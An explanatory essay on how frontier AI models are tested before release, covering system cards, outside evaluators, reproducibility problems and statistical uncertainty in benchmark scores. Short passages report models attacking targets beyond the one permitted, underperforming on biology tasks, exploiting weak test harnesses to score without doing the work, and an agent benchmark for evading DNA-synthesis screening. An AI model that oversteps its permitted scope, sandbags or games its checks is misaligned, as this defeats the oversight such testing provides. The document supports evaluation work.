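# Public, reproducible capability evaluation of frontier AI models and accountability for release decisions

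## Frontier models, capability tests and release: the background

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time it is developed. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, translate, answer medical questions and work through mathematics, whereas older systems did a single job such as recognising faces. Two recent examples are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released to the public in November 2026. Before releasing such a model, the developer measures what it can do, publishes some of the results and decides who may use it and with what restrictions.

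Most of that work happens inside the company that stands to gain from the release, while the consequences affect many people outside it. This raises three questions: how much of the testing other people can check, who has to answer for the decision within the company and before the public, and what the downsides of moving quickly are, given that delay has downsides too.

### Which models are at the frontier

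The definition is relative, since a model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next. That is awkward for lawmakers, who need a threshold that companies can know in advance. The European Union and California both base theirs on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, accept either threshold but also count a model as frontier, however much computation its training took, if there is evidence of dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking. Otherwise a developer could train a small but dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

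Many new models from leading companies are not at the frontier. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model "does not advance our capability frontier", because the company's Opus and Mythos models could already do more. Whether a model is at the frontier affects how much testing it gets. Evaluators often compare a new model's scores with those of a model they have already examined, and infer whether the risk is higher or lower. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a relative assessment. It is a sensible way to save work, though any mistake in the older assessment carries over into the new one.

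### What a capability test consists of

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides these tests into a task, the exact system under test, the conditions in which it runs, the criteria for a good answer and the metric that turns answers into a number. Tasks can be closed, where the model picks from a fixed list of answers, or open, where it must produce something new.

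The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is a closed one. An item puts a hard question about laboratory work with viruses, together with an image, and offers a set of answers. The model chooses, a program compares the choice with the answer key, and the score is the share of items it gets right. VCT is a benchmark: a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Human experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.)

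Even a multiple-choice score depends partly on the harness, the software that supplies prompts and tools, keeps any memory, handles retries and controls the run. Anthropic had recently updated its VCT software so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% with the old version, while Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59% with the new one. Anthropic regards differences of this size as meaningless for its risk assessment, which is reasonable given that the experts scored 22%, but they were enough to reverse the ranking of the two models.

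ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark of 869 challenges, tests agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the source code of a program with a known flaw, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then build a working attack and use it to run its own code on a separate target machine and retrieve a freshly generated secret string. A second AI system checks that the attack used the intended flaw and not another bug or shortcut. Models receive no credit for partial progress.

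Evaluators must specify much more here than for a multiple-choice item. OpenAI limited tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) but not elapsed time, and kept the test environment offline, partly to make cheating harder. Tokens, attempts, time and money make up the model's budget, and a generous budget can raise a score considerably. On SRE-Bench, where models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four independent tries at each.

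### Capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and help to humans

Developers run several other kinds of test before a release, and the terms for them are not settled. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the subject says that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology. People most often confuse what a model can do with what its safeguards allow it to do, and a single benchmark is enough to distinguish the two.

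Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has a benchmark for how well an AI agent can get past such screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for several versions of one model. A version without biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%, which measures the model's capability. In another version, OpenAI had switched off only the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so any refusals came from the model's own training. That version refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the full safeguards of the public product, the model refused 100%. These two refusal rates measure the safeguards rather than the model's underlying capability.

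Developers usually run dangerous-capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the training that makes it refuse, because otherwise a refusal would look like an inability. But Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

Tests of tendencies examine what a model does when it has a choice. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described giving models a difficult or impossible task and watching whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so a lack of skill cannot explain its result.

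Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person. Carro and colleagues exclude them from capability evaluation because such studies measure the person's performance and treat the model's help as an intervention. Uplift studies are expensive to do well. Anthropic reported an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. The exercise can compare specialists with generalists, but every team had the model, so the claim that the task was impossible without it rests on the participants' opinion. Testing that claim would require giving the same task to a group without the model.

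### From the end of training to the public

Training has two broad phases: pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data, and post-training, in which the developer shapes it into an assistant. Testing starts before the training or the safeguards are final. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training, tests several of them, and bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It runs most of these evaluations itself.

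The developer compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a count of twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A capability threshold is a level that requires stronger safeguards or bars release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold, and released the model in September 2026 with stronger protections.

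A company first decides who can access a model well before launch, when it lets its own staff use it. Before internal use, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass tests of how it tends to behave. It then limited access for an initial period before opening the model to more employees.

Outside testers evaluate the model next, and for GPT-6.2 Astra the dates are public. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, including the 2.1% refusal rate. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request on that benchmark even with the classifiers off. SecureBio received the configurations intended for launch on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The outside test changed the product, but SecureBio had one week with the launch configurations before its final report was due,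 and OpenAI had four days with that report before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the release and covers capabilities and safeguards under separate headings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the lower High threshold for biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI words the finding as "we" rather than attributing it to a named person. SecureBio's dates show when each model and report was handed over, but not when OpenAI decided to launch or who made that decision.

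Evidence published alongside a release reaches the public only after the decision has taken effect. SecureBio posted its own summary on 2 December, fifteen days after launch. A card can also change after publication. Nineteen days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests that it found it had configured wrongly.

Developers can release a model in stages or set different access for different users. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over some days, to paying subscribers and software developers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do biomedical or cybersecurity work.

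The people along this path see very different things.

| Actor | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every snapshot, all its own test records, use by its own staff | The same, plus evidence from public use |
| External evaluator | The versions that the developer supplies, for a limited time | The public product and its own records |
| Government institute | Versions that the developer supplies for testing | The public product and its own records |
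| Customer | For a chosen few, early access to try the model on their own work | The product, with safeguards that depend on the customer's status |
| Public | Announcements | The product, the system card and whatever outside testers publish |

Government institutes do much the same work as external evaluators, but they belong to a state and can brief ministers or regulators. OpenAI promised in August 2026 that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that the card for GPT-6.2 includes misaligned behaviour that the UK's AI Security Institute found. Customers mostly care whether the model is good at their job. Anthropic let some of them run their own tests on Claude Fable 5 before launch and included their feedback in its announcement. This feedback is useful to other buyers, but regulators can learn very little from it.

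### From "it scored 85%" to "it is safe enough"

"The model scored 85%" is a descriptive claim, while "the model is safe enough to release" is normative because it judges what ought to happen and how much risk is tolerable. Vishwarupe and colleagues count a claim in a research paper as normative if the authors use it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. Because this rule depends more on use than on wording, the same 85% is descriptive in a league table but part of a normative argument when a company cites it as a reason to launch.

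Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 for biological weapons risk shows how many steps lie between a test score and a release decision. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Both scores were above 0.80, the level Anthropic had decided to treat as notable, but the first was close enough to it that chance could have made the difference. From these results and other tests, the company concluded that the model may have reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which is significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a known kind of weapon. It said that it was hard to be certain and that it was treating the model as over the threshold as a precaution. It then judged that its safeguards made the risk of catastrophe low, "but still not negligible", and released the model.

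A critic could object to any of these steps. The 0.80 threshold might be in the wrong place, the tasks might poorly represent what a real attacker has to do, or the safeguards might be weaker than the company believes. More testing could help with all of these objections. It could not settle every dispute, because people who agree on every score may still disagree about whether a low but not negligible chance of catastrophe is acceptable in return for what the model offers.

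Descriptive claims also involve choices. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, excluding questions the model refused to answer. That score is suitable for assessing what the model knows, but not how much help an ordinary user would get. Because SecureBio states this choice, another team with the same access could count the refused questions and compute a new score. There is no such procedure for judging whether a model is "safe enough", so someone has to decide how much risk other people will bear and give reasons.

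## What another team needs to reproduce a result

Researchers call a result repeatable if the team that got it can get it again. It is reproducible if another team gets it with the same materials (questions, code, model and settings), and replicable if another team reaches the same conclusion with its own materials. Language models rarely give exactly the same answers twice, so "the same result" here means the same within the range that chance would produce.

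A result can have one of these properties without the others. The best-known example is a 2023 dispute over MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options per question.

### Three scores for one model

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the top model, scored far lower on the MMLU exam there than in Meta's paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face traced the gap to the software used to run the exam, which three groups had each written differently. The Berkeley team that created MMLU had published the original code, which Meta adapted. Stanford had written another version for a collection of tests called HELM. The leaderboard used a third, from the LM Evaluation Harness of the nonprofit EleutherAI.

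The prompts differed only slightly. The Harness left out an opening line that named the subject, and it put the word "Choices" before the options. The rules for reading the model's answer differed much more. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most likely of the four as the answer. HELM had the model generate its most likely output, whatever that was, and compared it with the right letter. Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives A a probability of 20%, each of the other letters less, and the irrelevant word "Zygote" 30%. The original code marks the model right, while HELM marks it wrong.

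The Harness instead calculated the probability of each complete answer, both letter and text, by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities. Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers tend to score lower unless the code also divides the total by the answer's length, which was optional.

Hugging Face put eight models through all three programs. These are the percentages for four of them.

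| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B ranked third with two of the programs and first with the Harness. No simple correction converts one column into another, because the Harness lowered the strong models' scores and raised that of GPT-NeoX-20B, which had been close to the 25% expected from guessing. The Harness also used a different prompt and scoring rule, so the table does not show how much each contributed. A bug may also have affected the scores. In a forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the leaderboard's version of the Harness split text into tokens incorrectly, and that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by around five points on average.

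The 48.8 was reproducible, since anyone who ran the same version of the Harness on the same model should have got it. But the conclusion that Falcon-40B beats LLaMA-65B was not replicable, because two other teams' separately written programs both scored LLaMA-65B higher. That opposite conclusion would have held up even if Meta had lost its code and nobody could reproduce its exact figure. A stricter replication would also use new questions, since all three programs used MMLU's. A score can also be only repeatable, for instance when a team can rerun its own test but keeps the prompts private.

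EleutherAI's contributors changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. That fixed one leaderboard, but a year later Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still listed several problems that made published MMLU scores hard to compare. Stanford ran many models with one simple set of prompts and published every prompt and prediction, so that readers who doubt a score can look at the answers behind it.

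*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman et al., 2024) presents what the developers of the Harness learned from three years of this work. It describes much of the necessary knowledge as tacit "folk knowledge", scattered among groups that do not share their conventions. This explains how three competent teams could write three different exams without noticing, since each had made sensible choices about details that seemed too small to mention.

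### What to fix and disclose

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, then tried to fill in a standard reporting card for existing models. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, lists no metric for six of eleven capability benchmarks. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the score of 84.8 on the mathematics test MATH-500 came from one attempt at each problem or several.

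The test questions need a version number and a date. Benchmark owners fix and replace questions, so two teams may otherwise run different tests without knowing it. Some answers also go out of date. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a question about who the country's prime minister is.

The exact prompt matters, as MMLU showed, and so does the number of worked examples in it. All three programs normally gave the model five worked examples first, which makes it less likely to answer with a word like "Zygote" instead of a letter. A team that gives none may get a lower score and wrongly blame the model. The order of the examples can also differ between programs.

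Grading is harder when the model writes an essay or a program. Evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, and another team then needs that model's version, its instructions and its rubric (the criteria for each mark). A grader can also make consistent errors, such as mistaking cautious answers for refusals, so ISED wants evaluators to disclose how thoroughly people checked its grades. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits of widely used agent benchmarks that found brittle or incomplete checking programs, as well as harnesses that a model could exploit to score without doing the task. Two teams that use the same flawed checker can reproduce the same wrong score.

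Another team needs the code that analyses the results as well as the code that runs the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does this by fitting a statistical curve to the model's successes and failures on many tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technical adjustment that keeps such curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting the mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A team that had copied METR's tasks, prompts and harness but written its own analysis could have got a different answer from identical test runs.

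Another team needs to know which version of the model was tested, which company hosted it, and whether safeguards were on. The developer may update a model without changing its name, and companies may host the same model differently. Some hosts use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and some accept shorter inputs.

Another team also needs the model's settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and reasoning effort, which controls how long it works before answering. Teams that use different reasoning efforts may in practice be testing different products. Even at temperature zero, the output can vary because of how the provider groups requests on its computers. A single run is therefore weak evidence, so a report should give the number of runs and how the team combined their results.

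An agent's tools and harness determine what the model can attempt. A model with internet access may find the answers online, and one working in a folder left over from an earlier run may find them there. Another team also needs to know the budgets. A team that gave GPT-6 Astra one try per SRE-Bench challenge instead of OpenAI's four would probably get a lower score, and could not know why unless OpenAI had stated the number of tries.

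### When to use the same prompt for every model

Shared software now handles much of this. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, queries models, handles errors, logs each run in a standard way and includes many public benchmarks. Teams no longer need to write their own MMLU programs, and they can exchange complete logs. But Inspect cannot detect whether a host has quantised a model, and teams must still choose a fair prompt themselves.

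Governments have been writing guidance on those choices. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a draft called NIST AI 800-2. The draft is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy alone is too narrow an objective and urged NIST to cover reliability too. NIST does not seem to have finished the guide. Its list of recent updates in early December 2026 shows no final version, though it also omits the January draft.

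The more detailed guidance is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the guidance was complete. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and takes from it three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

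Comparability and realism can conflict, most obviously over prompts. The network wants grading to be identical for every model in all cases, but says the choice of prompts and settings should depend on what evaluators want to learn. They should keep the prompt the same if they want to know how it works on different models, and adapt it to each model if they want to know what the model is capable of, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities.

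A team that adapts prompts can keep trying until it gets a high score by luck. Suppose twenty prompts are equally good, each with a true success rate of 60%, and a team tries them all on the same 50 items. If chance affects each prompt independently, the best will score about 73% on average. The network's remedy is to split the items into three groups with no overlap: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last group until they compute that score. They should also record every setting they tried and dropped, so that outsiders can see how much work went into each model.

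That record matters because models rarely get equal tuning effort. A developer may spend weeks tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. Both scores could be reproducible, but the comparison between them would be unfair. The network does not say how to equalise effort. Publishing two scores per model, one with a common prompt and one with the best prompt found, would at least show how much the scores depend on tuning.

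The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs, including the grader's, along with the exact version of the code. As a quick check on hosting, it suggests comparing results on a few items with the developer's published scores before the main run and investigating any large difference. It expects many of its practices to apply to tests of agents, but leaves those tests mostly to other guides, including the NIST draft. That is a considerable gap, because agent tests such as ExploitGym strongly influence release decisions.

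### Changing the software without losing the past

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and, at the same time, moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Scores from before and after the changes would normally not be comparable, since a higher score could come from the tasks, the software or the model's own ability.

METR separated the effects by running five models on the old tasks with both programs. Switching from Vivaria, the older program, to Inspect lowered Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 to 270 minutes and OpenAI o3's from 94 to 78, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. The estimates are so uncertain that all of them still fell within the earlier ranges. METR pointed out that this is a lenient test, because those ranges also allow for a different choice of tasks, and here the tasks were the same.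 So it compared each model's results task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that Vivaria suited those two models slightly better.

The new tasks changed the estimates more than the new software did. Together, the two changes raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days under the old method to 131 days under the new one. Someone who cites METR's trend without giving the version could therefore be off by about a month on the doubling time.

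This is good practice because METR published the awkward results along with the data, and the overlap lets readers judge the size of each effect. But METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, would have needed extensive changes to the harness, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Once a developer withdraws a model, even the team that first tested it cannot repeat the result.

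### A minimal run record

A usable record can fit on a page. PumpFault is an invented test in which a model reads a water pump's maintenance log and names the fault.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often can Model X find a pump's fault from its log? |
| Items | PumpFault 1.2.0, 200 logs: 4 for first experiments, 146 for tuning, 50 for the final score |
| Prompt | Full text in the file "main"; best of six on the tuning logs, with the other five and their scores alongside |
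| Examples shown | Two, always the same and in the same order |
| Answer extraction | The fault code on the last line; a missing code counts as wrong |
| Grader | Exact match on the code, then Model Y (version of 2 June 2026, rubric 1.1) judges the reasoning; it agreed with two engineers on 46 of 50 tuning answers |
| Code | Exact versions of the test code and the analysis code |
| Model | Model X, version of 14 October 2026, on the developer's own service, 3–5 November, safeguards on |
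| Settings | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort |
| Tools | Python and a spreadsheet reader, no internet |
| Harness | Inspect, with its version number; at most 40 steps; restarts only after server errors |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens and 30 minutes per attempt; $610 in total |
| Runs | Five per log, 250 in all |
| Result | 171 of 250 correct, or 68.4%; error bars in the analysis file |
| Irregularities | Nine attempts ran out of tokens and count as wrong; two restarted after server errors |
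| Logs | All 250 transcripts and Model Y's verdicts |
| Interests | The developer of Model X gave the team free access |

The row on irregularities could explain a disagreement between two teams' scores. If another team had no token limit and those nine attempts succeeded, its score would be 72%. The last row follows ISED's advice to disclose any relationship with the developer. When the questions are dangerous or have to stay secret, ISED suggests sharing more with trusted bodies than with the public, so a full record may exist that not everyone can read.

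### When a rerun costs a million dollars

Suppose a developer publishes a record like this for a test of 500 long agent tasks, with all the code and logs, and keeps the model available. Each task costs $2,000 to run, so the whole test costs $1 million, which no outside team can afford. The result is reproducible in principle, but nobody has reproduced it. One could object that publishing the record then achieves nothing, because readers still have to take the developer's word for the result.

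Much of the checking does not require a rerun, so the objection goes too far. An outside team can regrade the logged answers and redo the analysis for very little money, which is enough to find a mistake like METR's. It can also read the transcripts for signs that the model cheated. These checks cannot rule out that the developer ran the test three times and published the best run, or that the logs came from a different version of the model.

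A partial rerun helps with those. If the outside team chooses 50 tasks at random after the developer has published its logs, the developer cannot know in advance which results will be checked. Rerunning 50 tasks costs $100,000. For a score of around 60%, the margin of error with 50 tasks is about 14 percentage points either way, so the rerun could expose a gap like the one between LLaMA's scores but not settle a dispute over three points. A team could also replicate the conclusion with shorter, cheaper tasks, though it would have to argue that they measure the same ability. The network of institutes considers it an open question whether using cheaper versions of a test is good practice.

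The cost of checking a result depends on what the developer claims. One verified success is enough to show that a model can carry out a dangerous task, and a second team may be able to confirm it for $2,000. Showing that the model almost never succeeds takes many attempts. If it fails all 500 tasks, the true success rate is probably below 0.6%, but if an outside team runs only 50 and it fails them all, the rate could still be as high as 6%. Reassuring results are therefore the most expensive to check, and developers are most likely to cite them as a reason to release. It is fair to expect a developer that does so to pay for an independent rerun, or to give a public institute enough free access to do one.

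## How certain a score is

The 14-point margin of error for a rerun of 50 tasks comes from a formula that works for most test scores. A score is an estimate because the test could have included other questions of the same kind, some of them easier or harder for the model, and because the model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones, and the score as an estimate of the model's average over that supply.

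### The standard error

The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the true average by chance. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. For a model that scores 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 80% to 90%. If many teams each drew 198 fresh questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many.

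The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions on imaginary models whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer et al. recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. For a score of 85% on 198 questions, Wilson's method gives 79.4% to 89.3%, which is close to the formula's interval. The choice of method matters much more when a model scores zero on a short test of a dangerous capability.

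Questions are not always independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a test of school mathematics, are 250 problems each written in ten languages. A model that solves a problem in French will probably solve it in German too, so the ten versions carry less information than ten different problems would. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how closely scores agree within each group of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For Anthropic's models, its clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

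Running each question several times averages out the model's inconsistency but adds no new questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, falls by a third with two runs per question and by half with four, but never by more than two thirds. Evaluators should average the runs for each question first, then calculate the standard error across questions. In the PumpFault example, with five runs of each of 50 logs, counting all 250 attempts as separate questions would give a standard error of 2.9 points. The right figure would be closer to 6.6 if the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed a given log.

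Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make runs agree. A model might get one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The runs would then agree, but scores would vary more from question to question, so the overall score may be no more precise than before.

### Comparing two models question by question

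When two models take the same test, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on every question and calculating the standard error of those differences. This uses information that is lost by only checking whether the models' intervals overlap. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and changes the gap between them much less.

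Suppose Model A gets 168 of 198 questions right and Model B gets 158, a gap of 5.1 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is −2.4 to 12.5 points, so B could be the better model. But if the two models had the same result on 180 questions, while only A solved 14 of the others and only B solved 4, comparing them question by question gives an interval of 0.9 to 9.2 points, and A is probably better. If only A had solved 30 questions and only B had solved 20, the gap would be the same but the interval would be −1.9 to 12.0 points. Readers who see only the totals can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to publish the result for each question.

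Detecting a small gap between two models still takes many questions. Miller calculates that detecting a true gap of three points 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, even if the models' scores on each question do not vary between runs. In another of his examples, where answers do vary, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect only gaps of 13.2 points or more. Sampling ten answers per question lowers that to 7.5 points.

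### Accuracy on one test and on all similar questions

How wide an interval should be depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy, which Miller's formulas estimate, is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained. If a model gave identical answers on every run, one run would establish its benchmark accuracy exactly, but a score of 85% on 198 questions would still leave its generalized accuracy uncertain by about five points either way.

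Benchmark accuracy is enough for a leaderboard. A release decision usually needs generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions, because someone planning an attack will ask the model things that are not in the benchmark. Test writers do not draw questions at random from a well-defined pool, so "similar" only means similar to the ones they chose, and an interval around the score cannot show whether those questions measure the right thing.

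Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It gives each AI model an unknown ability and each question an unknown difficulty. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals the ability minus the difficulty. Software finds the values that best fit all the recorded answers. Analysts usually assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve, so the answers to all the other questions help estimate the difficulty of each one.

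NIST tested the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual exam Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The ordinary formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, one model may be better at GPQA Diamond without good evidence that it is better at graduate science.

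The technique also gives information about the questions. GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one of word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Their results were more consistent on any single table question than on a single logic question, but varied more from one table question to another.

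The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and they could be too narrow if the difficulties don't follow the assumed pattern. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

### Reading a system card with and without error bars

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives error bars for some scores but not others. Its summary table has none and bolds the best score in each row. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems, the bolded score is Claude Opus 5's 89.5%, ahead of Fable 5.1's 89.1%. With 300 problems, the standard error of each score could be as much as 1.8 points, so the 0.4-point gap is no reason to prefer Opus 5.

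The card gives much more detail on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%, with 15 trials per task and standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. Readers can calculate from these figures that the gap might be anywhere from about −1 to 8 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research, the standard errors are larger, at 3.5 to 4.5 points, but Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 52.6% to 29.0%, far more than chance would explain.

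Anthropic attributes most of the uncertainty behind these larger errors to the choice of tasks, since a given model solves two thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. That is a good explanation, but Anthropic also seems to have calculated the two sets of errors differently. The errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0 are almost exactly what the ordinary formula gives if every trial counts as a separate question. For generalized accuracy, that would be right only if all 66 tasks were equally hard, which is unlikely for a set that runs from computational biology to formal proofs. If their difficulties were spread evenly, the standard error would be nearly 4 points. Neither entry gives the formula, so a reader comparing the two could think Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a more precise test than it is.

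### No successes in thirty attempts

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and always fails. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as 9.5%.

Much lower success rates can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts has a 55% chance of failing all 30 attempts, but an attacker who can make 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, so three tries at each of ten tasks are weaker evidence about similar tasks than one try at each of thirty.

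### False alarms and missed dangers

A developer that sets a threshold can raise a false alarm by restricting a model that is actually below the threshold, or miss a danger by releasing a model above it without the necessary safeguards. Suppose a true success rate of 1% is tolerable and 10% is not, and the developer adds safeguards once the model reaches a certain number of successes.

| Rule | False alarm if the true rate is 1% | Missed danger if the true rate is 10% |
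|---|---|---|
| 30 attempts, act on 1 success | 26% | 4% |
| 30 attempts, act on 3 successes | 0.3% | 41% |
| 300 attempts, act on 12 successes | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

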